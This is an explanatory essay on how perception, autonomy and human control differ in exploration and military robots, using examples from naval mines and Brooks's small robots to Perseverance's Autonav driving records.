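# Perception and autonomy in exploration and military robots, and the risks to human control

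## What do perception, autonomy and control mean in a robot?

A robot is a machine that uses sensors to perceive its surroundings and motors to act on them. The motors are controlled by a computer program, a person or both. Scientists send robots where people cannot easily go, such as the surface of Mars or the water beneath an ice shelf. Armed forces use them to clear explosives, to watch an area for longer than any crew could stay awake and, in a growning number of wars, to attack. These robots differ greatly both in what they can perceive and in what they are allowed to do before a person has a say.

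Words like "smart" and "autonomous" blur the difference between how well a robot perceives and how much authority it has to act. A robot that perceives well but has no authority to act causes its operators quite different problems from one that perceives poorly but has full authority. Engineers hope that better perception and more independence will make robots better at their jobs, but a common worry is that the same qualities will make them harder to predict, supervise and stop. Testing either idea requires treating perception and autonomy separately.

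### From sensor to action

Most robots repeat a cycle of four steps. The sensors produce a signal, and software interprets it as a fact about the world. The software then picks an action that suits that fact and the robot's goal, and the motors carry it out. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again.

A robot arm under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s shows how simple the cycle can be. An operator could write a short program for it to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled outward. If the force on the arm rose above a threshold, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm moved back, let go and began another turn. If the force stayed low, the nut had come free and the program ended. Interpretation consisted only of comparing the force with the threshold, and planning only of choosing whether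 to turn again or stop.

People can take over any of the steps. In teleoperation, a person continuously steers a robot from a distance. The robot senses and moves, while the person interprets and plans. Under supervisory control, a computer runs the whole cycle for short periods and in restricted conditions, while a person watches, occasionally reprograms it and takes the controls when needed. The nut program is an example of supervisory control.

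### What a robot can perceive

Perception is what a robot can sense and interpret. It can be divided into levels, with each higher level adding more interpretation of the raw signal before the program uses it.

A contact switch provides the simplest kind of robot perception. When the bumper of an early robot vacuum cleaner hits a chair leg, it closes a switch, and the program backs the machine up and turns it. The switch gives only a yes-or-no signal and cannot detect the chair leg before the collision.

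The next step is a distance map. NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in 2004, carried pairs of cameras set slightly apart. A nearby rock shifts more between the left and right images than a distant one does, and the software used these shifts to calculate the distance and height of each visible patch of ground. It could then mark steps too tall to climb and slopes too steep to cross. Such a map records only shape, so firm ground and soft sand look the same on it if they have the same shape.

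Object recognition software labels the objects in a robot's camera images. Engineers at Queensland University of Technology built an underwater vehicle, COTSbot, to find crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and kill them by injection. Its software learned from many images to pick out the starfish on a cluttered reef. Such software sorts objects into categories that its makers chose beforehand, so it gives an object outside those categories the wrong label or none.

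The highest level of perception is interpreting a scene, which means working out how the objects in it relate to one another and to some purpose. In 2023 Google showed a robot arm running RT-2, which builds on a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images and text and produces text, including plans or commands). When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, the robot picked up a rock, a choice it could not have made from a list of object names alone. A military robot would need the same kind of interpretation to recognise that a soldier is surrendering, as well as recognising the soldier.

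More advanced perception doesn't replace the simpler kinds. A robot that can name every object in a room still needs to measure how far away the wall is. Errors also become harder to spot as perception becomes more advanced. An engineer can usually find a broken switch with a meter, but recognition software can give an object the wrong name with a high confidence score.

### What a robot may decide

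Autonomy concerns decisions. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, treats a capability as autonomous if people have delegated it to the machine. The report notes that engineers first applied the word to a simple mechanism, the fly-ball governor of the steam engine, whose spinning weights swing outward as the engine speeds up and so throttle the steam. Saying that a robot "decides" likewise means only that its mechanism or program selects one action over another without a person choosing. A full description of a robot's autonomy therefore lists which decisions it makes alone, over what area and for how long.

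The Board also borrows from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon the principle that a robot's information, computing time and algorithms limit what it can do. Robots get information through perception, so poor perception limits which decisions a robot can make well, but its owners can still hand the other decisions over to it.

The best-known attempt to measure autonomy is in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their arms. It set out ten levels, from full human control to full computer control. The table paraphrases a version of the list from 2000, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*.

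| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action, with no help |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
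| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Different levels on the list describe different things. Levels 1 to 4 are about who comes up with the options, and levels 5 and 6 are about who makes the final decision. From level 7 on, the computer makes the final decision, and the levels differ in what the person finds out afterwards. Some real machines don't fit any particular level. For example, a few fighter aircraft carry a system that gives the pilot no advice about the mission but takes over and pulls the aircraft up moments before it would hit the ground.

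Sheridan himself helped to make the scheme more flexible. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. These correspond closely to sensing, interpreting, planning and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. *What to Automate* (2013) defines the *type* of automation as the function that the machine supports, and the *level* as how people and the machine divide control over that function.

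A reconnaissance drone might fly a programmed route by autopilot and sweep its camera automatically. Its software draws boxes around vehicles in the video, some of them wrongly, and an analyst checks them. A person then decides which vehicle to follow, without automated help. The drone is highly automated in acquiring information and in flying, about half automated in analysis, and barely automated in deciding. Because these levels differ so much, an average would not accurately describe any of the four functions.

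### Why one number misleads

The Defense Science Board went further and told the Pentagon to drop "levels of autonomy" altogether. It argued mainly that a mission consists of many functions, several running at once, and that people and computers can split each one differently and change the split during the mission. So a vehicle can be at several levels at the same time. The Board also thought that the levels had done practical harm. Sheridan's scheme was meant to describe how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given time, but military planners had turned it into a roadmap, with higher levels as milestones. The resulting vehicles had clever functions but coped badly with surprises and needed extra staff to compensate.

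Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, discuss the Board's report and distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to look after itself and get the task done. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other, and such mismatches cause problems. People over-trust a machine when they give it more freedom than it can handle, and under-rely on it when they give it less. The paper's example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers. NASA had built in capabilities for autonomous action but feared the consequences of a failure, so a large team of engineers directed the rovers in detail.

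That example shows that autonomy is partly a matter of permission. The team on Earth can give a rover more autonomy from one day to the next without changing its cameras or software, but permission alone doesn't change the rover's ability to perceive.

The four-stage model avoids the worst of these objections because it doesn't rely on a single number. But Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may poorly describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match observed behavior. The stages are safer for describing what a machine does than for predicting how its operator will perform.

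### Four machines

If perception and autonomy really are separate, every combination of high and low should exist. It does.

The old moored contact mine perceives almost nothing. Metal horns stick out of its casing, and when a hull bends one of them, a glass tube inside breaks, acid flows into a battery and the current fires the charge. The horn is a contact switch, the simplest level of perception. Yet the mine may wait for years and then explode without anyone's approval, so it is fully autonomous in its one function, detonating, even though it cannot tell a warship from a ferry. Later mines respond to a ship's magnetic field or engine noise, so they perceive more but are no more autonomous.

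A piloted camera drone is the opposite case. It may carry a zoom lens, a heat-sensitive camera and software that marks every person in view, but the pilot still chooses every turn and where to aim. The drone does make some decisions, since a small computer adjusts the rotors many times a second to keep it level, but it doesn't decide where to go or what to do there. Cases like this make it hard to describe the autonomy of a vehicle as a whole.

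A simple tethered vehicle has little perception and little autonomy. Engineers lower it into flooded pipes and tanks on a cable that carries power and commands down and a murky picture back up. Without a person at the joystick, the vehicle hangs in the water.

A rover that maps the ground and steers itself has relatively high perception and autonomy. People on Earth give it a destination. The rover photographs the ground ahead, builds a distance map, picks a path around the obstacles, drives a little way and repeats the process.

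Bradshaw and colleagues similarly note that a household thermostat does its one narrow job without help until someone puts it somewhere its designers never had in mind. A machine can easily act alone when its task is small and its surroundings stay the same. Perception makes it possible to act alone in places that vary. The mine can do so without perception only because its makers accepted that it would attack whatever touched it.

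### What human control consists of

Human control can also be divided into five abilities: setting the robot's task, foreseeing what it will do, observing what it is doing, correcting it, and stopping it. Operators can lose some of these abilities while keeping others.

The pilot of the camera drone has all five for as long as the radio link holds. So does the operator of the tethered vehicle, who can also haul it out by the cable. People set a Mars rover's task and can foresee its behaviour fairly well, but a radio signal takes between three and 22 minutes to arrive, so they observe the rover after a delay and any correction arrives late. With a naval mine, people can foresee that whatever bends a horn will set it off, but not which ship that will be. Once the crew has laid the mine, people usually cannot observe it, correct it or call it off without sending a minesweeper. The Defense Science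 Board maintains that people supervise all autonomous systems at some level, but for a mine this is true only in that somebody chose where to put it and what would set it off.

The crudest of the four machines is also the one humans control least, which is reason enough not to treat control as simply the absence of autonomy. Researchers disagree about how much increasing a robot's autonomy reduces human control.

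Who sets the task also matters. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people how much in control they would feel with four kinds of household robot. Participants felt more in control of a robot they had programmed themselves than of one its manufacturer had programmed, although both acted alone. They did not feel significantly more in control of a robot steered remotely by a hired operator than of the fully autonomous one. The participants were a small and mostly young group rating imagined robots, and feeling in control is not the same as having control. Still, saying that a human is steering a robot does not specify whether that human is the user or someone else.

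People's ability to foresee and observe a robot's actions depends heavily on what the robot reports. Bradshaw and colleagues call machines "strong silent automation" when they are capable but give people too few signals to tell what they are doing or will do next. The upper levels of the old ten-point scale describe this loss of information. By level 8, the person has lost the veto and learns what happened only by asking.

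For correcting and stopping, engineers and soldiers use a different shorthand, based on where a person stands relative to the cycle of sensing and acting, or "loop":

- A person *in the loop* must approve each action before the machine takes it (level 5 on the scale).
- A person *on the loop* watches and may veto, and if nobody objects the machine goes ahead (level 6).
- A person *out of the loop* has no chance to act in time, whether or not a report arrives afterwards (levels 7 to 10).

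The idea predates its use in debates about weapons. Gawron describes a scheme that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995, in which the human agrees to the system's choice, can only veto it, or does nothing. There is sometimes good reason to leave people out of the loop. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run distant spacecraft that way because a fault could do its damage, or a scientific opportunity could pass, before a command from Earth arrived.

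These positions apply to individual decisions rather than whole robots. The rover's team is in the loop when it chooses a destination, but out of it when the rover chooses which side of a rock to pass. Positions can also change without anyone planning it. An operator who can veto a drone's next move is on the loop, but if jamming cuts the link, the operator is out of it, regardless of the role described in the manual. An operator who has only two seconds to use a veto may also be out of the loop in practice.

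A person's formal role can overstate how much control they really have. An officer who must approve every shot is in the loop, even with only four seconds to decide, one blurred image and no idea why the software picked that target. People who call for *meaningful* human control, mainly over weapons, want control to be real in practice as well as in form. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In Liu and Xu's account, people must be able to take part at the critical stages of a system's operation in a way that they understand, that lets them intervene and that leaves them answerable for the result. In practice, this means that people have to understand how the system reaches its decisions, and the means of intervening have to work.

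The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave the idea a theoretical basis drawn from work on moral responsibility. Liu and Xu summarise it as two conditions. The mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons for and against that action, especially strong ones, and it must belong to the person who is to answer for the action. The contact mine fails the first condition badly, because once laid it would explode against a hospital ship as readily as against a destroyer.

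Governments took up the phrase at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. It still has no universally accepted definition, and Liu and Xu note that the United States has criticised it as too subjective and ambiguous to put into practice.

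## When does it pay to let a robot decide for itself?

People usually let a robot decide for itself because asking a person first takes too long. This happens when the signal delay is long, the link has little bandwidth, the link is broken, or events are over before anyone can react. Letting the robot decide saves time, but it also means that nobody is there to catch the robot's mistakes. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both the time saved and the harm from those mistakes.

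### Four conditions that favour delegation

Delay is the easiest of the four to measure, because radio signals travel at the speed of light. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so a signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach it, and a command and its reply take about 2.6. Equipment along the way adds more. NASA's *VIPER Lunar Operations* gives a delay of 6 to 10 seconds for VIPER, a rover that NASA plans to send to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. The delay to Mars is much longer, and NASA plans for round trips of 20 to 40 minutes with its rovers there. It was near the top of that range in December 2025, when engineers used the AI model Claude to help plan a drive for the rover Perseverance. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, by Claude's maker, Anthropic, puts the one-way trip at about 20 minutes.

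Low bandwidth limits how much of the robot's surroundings a person can see. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) simulated a geological survey with a remote rover at a Moon-like site and concluded that operators need more than five video frames a second. NASA (2022) lists the VIPER rover's link as 256 kilobits a second towards Earth and only 2 kilobits a second towards the rover. At five frames a second, that leaves about six kilobytes per frame, enough for a small or very blurred picture. A sharp photograph of one megabyte would take 31 seconds to send, three times the longest signal delay. A robot that interprets its pictures on board only has to send the result.

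A broken communications link is a reason to let a robot decide for itself only if the robot cannot wait for the link to return. The VIPER rover will lose contact with Earth for two weeks of every month, when Earth drops below the horizon at the lunar pole. It will hibernate through each blackout on high ground chosen in advance, where its panels get enough sunlight to keep it from freezing. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and wait in this way. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020), by a team mostly from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, says that rovers on the icy worlds of the outer solar system may have to operate for several Earth days without human input. In war an enemy can break the link on purpose, as jammers do in Ukraine.

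Some events happen too fast for a robot to wait for an operator's instructions, even over a perfect link. A walking robot whose leg slips has a fraction of a second to shift its weight. A communication delay makes such events more common. A lunar rover, for example, may tip over before its driver sees the first sign of it.

### What waiting costs

People who control a machine through a delay tend to make a move, stop until they can see the result, and then make the next one. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators of a remote mechanical hand did this without being told to. Ferrell could use measurements made without a delay to predict how long a task would take with one.

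Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with a more capable arm. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole over a peg. They saw the arm only on a screen, and a loop of tape between two video recorders delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds. All three made a move, then waited to see the result before making the next, and the tasks took about ten times as long as without the delay. The average time rose linearly with the number of waits.

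The routine reduces to a formula. If a task has N steps, each step takes a time t, and the operator waits a time d after each one, the total time is

T = N(t + d)

A robot that decides on board doesn't wait for approval, so it needs only N × t, the number of steps times the duration of each. A rover that has to make 200 steps of 30 seconds each would finish in 100 minutes. If it waited for approval at every step, with a 20-minute round-trip signal delay between Earth and Mars, it would need 200 × 1,230 seconds, or about 68 hours. With the 40-minute delay of December 2025, it would need 135 hours. On the Moon, where the delay is eight seconds, it would need just over two hours.

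Whether step-by-step approval is practical depends on the ratio of d to t. Under such approval, the Mars rover would stand still 98% of the time and the Moon rover 21%. NASA can therefore drive VIPER in steps of about 4.5 metres, with a driver choosing each one. Because the delay is short, computers at mission control can also turn the rover's pictures into hazard maps, so it needs less onboard perception.

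However, the formula overestimates how well remote drivers perform, because it assumes that a delay only adds waiting time. In a companion experiment to the one on video rates, raising the delay from at most 0.4 seconds to 2.6 seconds made exploration take 150% longer. Litaker, Beaton and colleagues (2025), in *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, had people drive a simulated Moon buggy. With a delay, they drove more slowly, braked more often and reported a significantly higher workload, but they still completed every route, even at eight seconds. The drivers at six and eight seconds had more training and better displays than those at four, so the results don't show how much harder each extra second made the job.

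The number of steps can also change. Delay does the most damage to precise work, because lining something up takes many small moves and Black's students had to wait after each one. Positioning took up a larger share of the total time with the delay than without it. Narrowing the hole in the plate made no clear difference to positioning without a delay, but a significant one with it.

Mars rovers receive their commands in batches, usually once a Martian day, rather than one approved step at a time, and the team sees the results later. If each batch holds b steps, the team waits N/b times instead of N, but each wait lasts most of a day. A team willing to plan only 20 steps ahead needs ten Martian days for the 200 steps, while a team that can plan all 200 at once needs one. Batching still involves delegation, because the team approves the plan but the rover must either follow it blindly or make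 some choices of its own while carrying it out.

### What unchecked mistakes cost

Suppose that each decision a robot makes without a check has a probability e of being wrong. The probability that it is right is 1 − e, and the probability that n decisions in a row are all right is (1 − e)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^n

A robot that errs once in a thousand decisions has about an 18% chance of making at least one error over the 200 steps of the rover example, and about an 86% chance over 2,000 steps. To keep the risk over 2,000 steps to 5%, the robot could make no more than one error in about 39,000 decisions.

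Whether a robot should decide for itself depends on how far an error would set the mission back. Delegating a decision saves the wait d for a person's answer but adds an average delay of e times the setback from an error, where e is the robot's error rate, assuming a person would have caught every mistake. With a 20-minute wait and e = 0.001, delegation saves time on average if a typical error sets the mission back by less than 1,000 × 20 minutes, or about two weeks. On the Moon, with an eight-second wait, the limit for the same robot is a little over two hours. Passing a rock on the slower side is well within both limits, but getting permanently stuck in sand, as the rover Spirit did in 2009, far exceeds them. So even on Mars, it makes sense to delegate decisions that somebody can undo and leave the others to people.

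Engineers can also stop errors from building up by having a second program check each decision. In simulations by Abcouwer and colleagues, Perseverance's navigation software ranks 1,694 possible paths of about six metres. A slower safety program then works down the list, calculating whether the rover would tilt too far or scrape its underside. The team trained a neural network to predict the safety program's results, so that safe paths would appear nearer the top. The network was right 95.3% of the time on 2,500 maps it had not trained on. A robot that was right that often would probably make an error within 15 decisions if nothing else checked them. But the network only helps to sort the list, and the safety program still checks a path before the rover takes it, so a wrong prediction mostly wastes computing time. The rover also drives only the first metre or so of its chosen path before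 it plans again.

These calculations all assume that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. In practice, one cause can produce many errors. Suppose a robot's software never errs on rock but misjudges every patch of soft sand, and one drive in a thousand is entirely on sand while the rest stay on rock. The average error rate is still 0.001, but the chance of any error in a 200-step drive is 0.1% instead of 18%, and all 200 decisions on the sandy drive are wrong. When errors share a cause, the formula overstates how often a drive goes wrong and doesn't show how many decisions fail when one does.

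A second check may not help if it can fail for the same reason as the first. The neural network and the safety program both use the same map of heights, so both could miss soft ground that has a safe shape.

### Many simple robots instead of one clever one

A designer can limit the harm from errors by making each decision more reliable, or by making robots so cheap that losing one hardly matters. Brooks and Flynn (1989), in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, proposed exploring the planets with such cheap robots. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had spent more than four years building small mobile robots.

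Brooks and Flynn argued that when a mission has a single large rover, its planners add tests and spare parts to avoid losing it, which raises the price and makes a loss even worse. The planners also keep the rover off rough ground that might be scientifically interesting. Brooks and Flynn wanted to send many mass-produced robots of one or two kilograms instead, with no control from Earth. Each robot could be less reliable than a large rover, because the mission would survive the loss of a few.

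They also expected full autonomy to make missions more reliable. A robot that measures the force on its own legs can respond at once, whereas a correction from Earth arrives minutes or hours late. A robot that takes no commands from the ground also needs far less communications equipment and no staff to maintain the link, so fewer things can go wrong. Black's experiment gives some support to the point about force. His students could not feel what the remote arm touched, so they sometimes accidentally pressed it hard against the table and wasted several rounds of moving and waiting before they noticed.

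The robots ran on what Brooks called the subsumption architecture, which has no central map and no planner. The designer connects sensors to motors through simple rules, stacked in layers so that higher layers can override lower ones. The group's first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that grew stronger as the object got closer, so the robot backed away from anyone who approached. The next layer sent it in a new random direction about every ten seconds. The top layer steered it towards distant places, while the bottom layer kept it from hitting things on the way.

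Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing about a kilogram, took 12 weeks to design and build. It could walk over rough terrain even though no part of its program chose where to put its feet. Each leg followed its own rules, such as coming down if it was up, and further layers of the program adjusted the legs when the body pitched. Genghis made plenty of errors but could recover from most of them. Missed footholds did little harm because a small robot doesn't fall far, and Genghis could keep moving a trapped leg until it came free.

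These robots had simple perception and planning but were fully autonomous. Brooks and Flynn took the combination furthest with "gnat robots", imagined machines weighing milligrams that a factory would print on silicon like computer chips. A gnat might hop across Mars until it detected a certain chemical, then anchor itself and uncover a tiny reflector for an orbiter's laser to find. It could signal a few bits but receive no commands, so nobody could correct or stop it after release. People would know the rules each gnat followed but would find it harder to predict where a million of them would end up.

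The evidence for the proposal came from laboratory robots. Brooks and Flynn thought that millions of tiny robots could invade a planet "within a few years", which was far too optimistic. Small robots have since flown in small numbers. In 2018, for example, the Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2 dropped two hopping robots of about a kilogram each onto the asteroid Ryugu.

The protection gained by sending many robots also depends on their failing independently. If each of ten robots has a 30% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing all ten is about six in a million. But mass-produced robots share a design, so dust that jams one leg joint may jam every joint of that type. If a fault that disables the whole batch has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of losing all ten is at least 5%, however many spares the mission carries. Brooks and Flynn suggested that the robots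 need not all be alike, but their reason was to let them carry different instruments.

### Where simple reactions fall short

Simple robots can do precise work when contact can guide their movement. Herbert, another robot from the same laboratory, collected soda cans from people's desks without an exact model of the desk. Its arm used local sensors to find a can and line up two fingers on either side of it. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. But Genghis could ignore where it stepped only because one spot was about as good as another. A robot that has to drill into a particular vein of rock, or return to a sample it left last week, needs some record of where things are.

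Heavy instruments are a harder problem for small robots. NASA (2024) expects that in some areas near the lunar pole ice will be stable only 50 to 100 centimetres below the surface, so VIPER carries a drill, and the rover has a mass of about 490 kg. A robot without an anchor cannot push a drill down with more than its own weight, and a one-kilogram robot on the Moon weighs about as much as an apple does on Earth. Brooks and Flynn answered that scientists could rethink the size and type of their instruments, and that robots with months to spare could move soil by slow grinding. They also suggested that a large rover could carry a few small ones and send them to places too risky for it to enter. In that version, the large rover still carries the heavy instruments, and the small robots do not replace it.

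The robots' most serious weakness is that they are bad at telling objects apart. One of the group's vision programs made a robot follow moving objects reliably, but the robot would follow anything that moved. It chased a black trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a drinking mug. Genghis stood still until its heat sensors detected a person walking past, and then, as Brooks and Flynn jokingly put it, attacked. Reactions like these, harmless in a laboratory, would be dangerous in an underwater robot that injected poison into anything shaped roughly like a starfish.

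Making a robot cheap enough to lose reduces the cost of errors that destroy it, such as falling into a crater, but not the harm that its errors do to anything else. A contact mine is cheap, for example, but it can still damage a ferry that hits it.

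## Has more autonomy made Mars rovers explore better?

NASA has sent a few large, expensive rovers to Mars instead of the many cheap robots that Brooks and Flynn proposed, and each generation has perceived and decided more than the last. The newest, Perseverance, landed in February 2021. According to Engadget's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-world driving distance*, it had driven 45.22 km by 11 October 2026, breaking Opportunity's record of 45.16 km. Perseverance took five and a half years to break the record, which Opportunity had taken nearly 15 years to set.

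Perseverance covers ground faster than the earlier rovers did. But it also has better computers, and its team sometimes puts driving ahead of science, so autonomy doesn't account for all of the difference. The rover is on Mars to study rocks, so driving further doesn't by itself mean it explores better.

### How Perseverance finds a path

People on Earth send the rover a route as a string of waypoints, and its driving software, Autonav, finds the way from each one to the next. According to Abcouwer and colleagues, the software first measures the ground from pairs of pictures, as on Spirit and Opportunity. It then makes a height map by sorting the measured points into the square cells of a grid and giving each cell the average height of its points.

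The software turns the height map into a coarser map that gives each cell a penalty. The penalty is higher if the cell is tilted, rough or slow to cross, and infinite if the tilt is extreme or people have put the area off limits. Ground that the cameras have not yet seen gets a higher penalty than ground known to be flat.

The software then lists candidate paths. The rover cannot steer its wheels while driving, so every path consists of turns on the spot and fixed curves. Each path combines one of 14 opening turns (including no turn) with one of 11 three-metre curves and then one of another 11, which gives the 1,694 paths mentioned earlier (14 × 11 × 11). The software ranks them by driving time, the cost of the cells they cross and the estimated cost of getting from the end of the path to the goal.

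The safety program then checks the top-ranked paths at intervals along their length. For each wheel, it finds the lowest and highest ground the wheel might touch. It uses these heights to calculate the worst possible tilt, suspension angles and clearance under the rover's belly, and rejects the path if any of them breaks a limit. Because the program assumes the worst case, it sometimes rejects a path the rover could have driven. Once a path passes, the rover drives the first metre of it and the cycle starts again.

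It also has to keep track of how far it has really gone. Counting wheel turns is not enough, because wheels slip on loose ground. Visual odometry picks out features such as pebbles in one picture, finds them again in the next and calculates how the rover must have moved between the two. Comparing this with the wheel count gives a measure of slip, which Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, define as

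slip = |p_wheels − p_cameras| / d_wheels

Here p_wheels is the rover's position estimated from its wheels, p_cameras is its position estimated from its cameras, and d_wheels is the distance the wheels rolled. If the wheels roll one metre but the pictures show that the rover moved only 40 cm straight ahead, the slip is 60%.

### Faster computers and the 5 km records

Every NASA rover since Sojourner in 1997 could do some driving by itself. The main change has been in how much ground the rover can measure and how long it must stand still to do so. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues) gives figures for each rover, along with its shortest time to cover 5 km.

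| Rover and landing year | Stereo pixels processed per step | Pause per step when driving itself | Fewest Martian days to cover 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sojourner, 1997 | 20 | Unknown | Never did (104 m in total) |
| Spirit, 2004 | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 2 minutes | 594 |
| Opportunity, 2004 | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 2 minutes | 96 |
| Curiosity, 2012 | 40,000 to 200,000 | About 2 minutes | 240 |
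| Perseverance, 2021 | 240,000 to 1,200,000 | Usually none, unless steering | 31 |

Sojourner's processor ran at 2 MHz, Spirit's and Opportunity's at 20 MHz, and Curiosity's at 133 MHz. Perseverance has two computers of Curiosity's type, one used only for processing images, with a chip that helps by matching image pairs. This lets the rover plan its next move while driving.

Earlier teams rarely used autonomous driving because of the two-minute pause. Spirit and Opportunity could go at most half a metre before stopping to compute, according to *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and operates Perseverance. Driving 100 metres autonomously would have required at least 200 pauses, or nearly seven hours of standing still. So people planned most of the driving, and Autonav accounted for less than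 7% of it on the missions before Perseverance.

The table doesn't show a steady gain from better perception. Spirit and Opportunity had the same cameras, computers and software, yet one took six times as long as the other to cover 5 km. Curiosity could process four times as many pixels as Opportunity but took two and a half times as long. Where a rover landed and what its scientists wanted from it evidently mattered a great deal. Because the table uses each rover's fastest 5 km, it also favours rovers that drove farther in total, since they had more 5 km stretches to choose from.

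### One rover, two very different paces

The most informative comparison is between two periods of Perseverance's mission. The rover drove 4,927.8 metres in its first 13 months on Mars, then 5,063.4 metres in 31 Martian days in March and April 2022, about twelve times the earlier daily average. Rankin and colleagues explain that the science team wanted to reach an ancient river delta and agreed to put driving first. The mission cut back science observations, ruled out all work with the robotic arm and often cancelled midday radio contacts so that the rover could keep driving.

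The engineers also added software for drives lasting several days, but the cameras and computers were the same as before. Part of the slow start was unavoidable, since the team spent the first 98 days checking that everything worked. Autonomy made it possible to drive more than 200 metres in a day, and Autonav planned 94.8% of the distance during the campaign. But most of the change in pace must have come from what people asked the rover to do, since the team had other uses for its time for most of the previous year.

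The planners also picked a route that suited the software. The delta was 2.4 km away in a straight line, across a field of sand ripples and rocky outcrops where they expected the rover to cover less than 50 metres on many days. They sent it 4.8 km around the field instead, expecting 200 to 250 metres a day. At 50 metres a day, the short route would have taken 48 days of driving, while the long one would take 19 to 24 at the higher speeds. The detour was sensible, but about half of the record distance came from avoiding ground that Autonav handles badly.

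The campaign was also fairly predictable. The planners forecast 22 drives and the rover needed 24. Terrain stopped only one of them early. A software bug was more disruptive, since it restarted the rover's computer in mid-drive and kept it from driving for four days.

Comparisons with other rovers are weaker evidence. Perseverance runs on plutonium and Opportunity ran on sunlight, so Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026) calls the comparison between them unfair. Curiosity has the same kind of power source as Perseverance. It had driven 38.15 km by October 2026, an average of about 2.7 km a year, compared with 8 km a year for Perseverance. But Curiosity's damaged wheels limited its use of autonomous driving, and its team gave priority to sampling. By the end of the 2022 campaign, Curiosity had driven 1,117 metres with Autonav over its whole mission, less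 than a quarter of what Perseverance drove that way in a month.

Nobody has sent two rovers across the same ground, one with Autonav and one without. The closest comparison is an informed guess by Tyler Del Sesto, who had worked on Autonav for seven years when Perseverance crossed a dense boulder field called Snowdrift Peak in the summer of 2023. He told JPL that the crossing took six days of autonomous driving and that Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more days.

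The rover spent most of its five weeks at Snowdrift Peak, from 26 June to 31 July, on things other than driving, including the study of two boulders. If Del Sesto is right, autonomy cut the driving time to a third but shortened the whole stay by only about a quarter. That saving is still valuable to a mission with limited time, though none of these comparisons measures what the scientists found with the extra time. Ken Farley, the mission's project scientist, also saw a drawback in faster driving. Scientists have less time to decide whether to stop at a feature, because it may be on the horizon one day and behind the rover the next.

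### What "90% autonomous" means

In JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), one of its researchers says that more than 90% of the rover's journey "has relied on autonomous driving", a figure JPL has often given. The mission's records support this figure only under a broad definition of autonomy.

*Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, breaks down the distance Perseverance had driven up to December 2025 by driving mode. The rover covered 75.3% of the distance in the mode that lets it steer itself around hazards. For another 23.4%, it followed a path sent from Earth and ignored whatever its image processing found. For 0.6%, it followed such a path but was ready to stop at an obstacle.

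An earlier paper, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, explains the difference between the 75% and 90% figures. It counts a drive as autonomous if the rover was mapping the terrain, whether or not it acted on the map. Its breakdown covers the first 30 km, up to September 2024.

| What the rover did | Share of distance | Average speed (m/h) | Longest in one day (m) |
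|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped the ground and steered around hazards | 75% | 91.8 | 331 |
| Mapped the ground and stopped at hazards | 0.6% | 101.5 | 36 |
| Mapped the ground but followed the human path regardless | 15% | 99.7 | 78 |
| Followed the human path with visual odometry only | 8% | 99.0 | 74 |
| Followed the human path without using images | 1% | 108.8 | 40 |

The first three rows add up to about 91%. In the third row the rover had perception without autonomy, because it measured the ground but had no authority to change course. So Perseverance has analysed the terrain over about nine-tenths of its journey and chosen its own way over three-quarters of it. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) uses more careful wording, reporting that the mission had used Autonav to "evaluate" 88% of the first 17.7 km.

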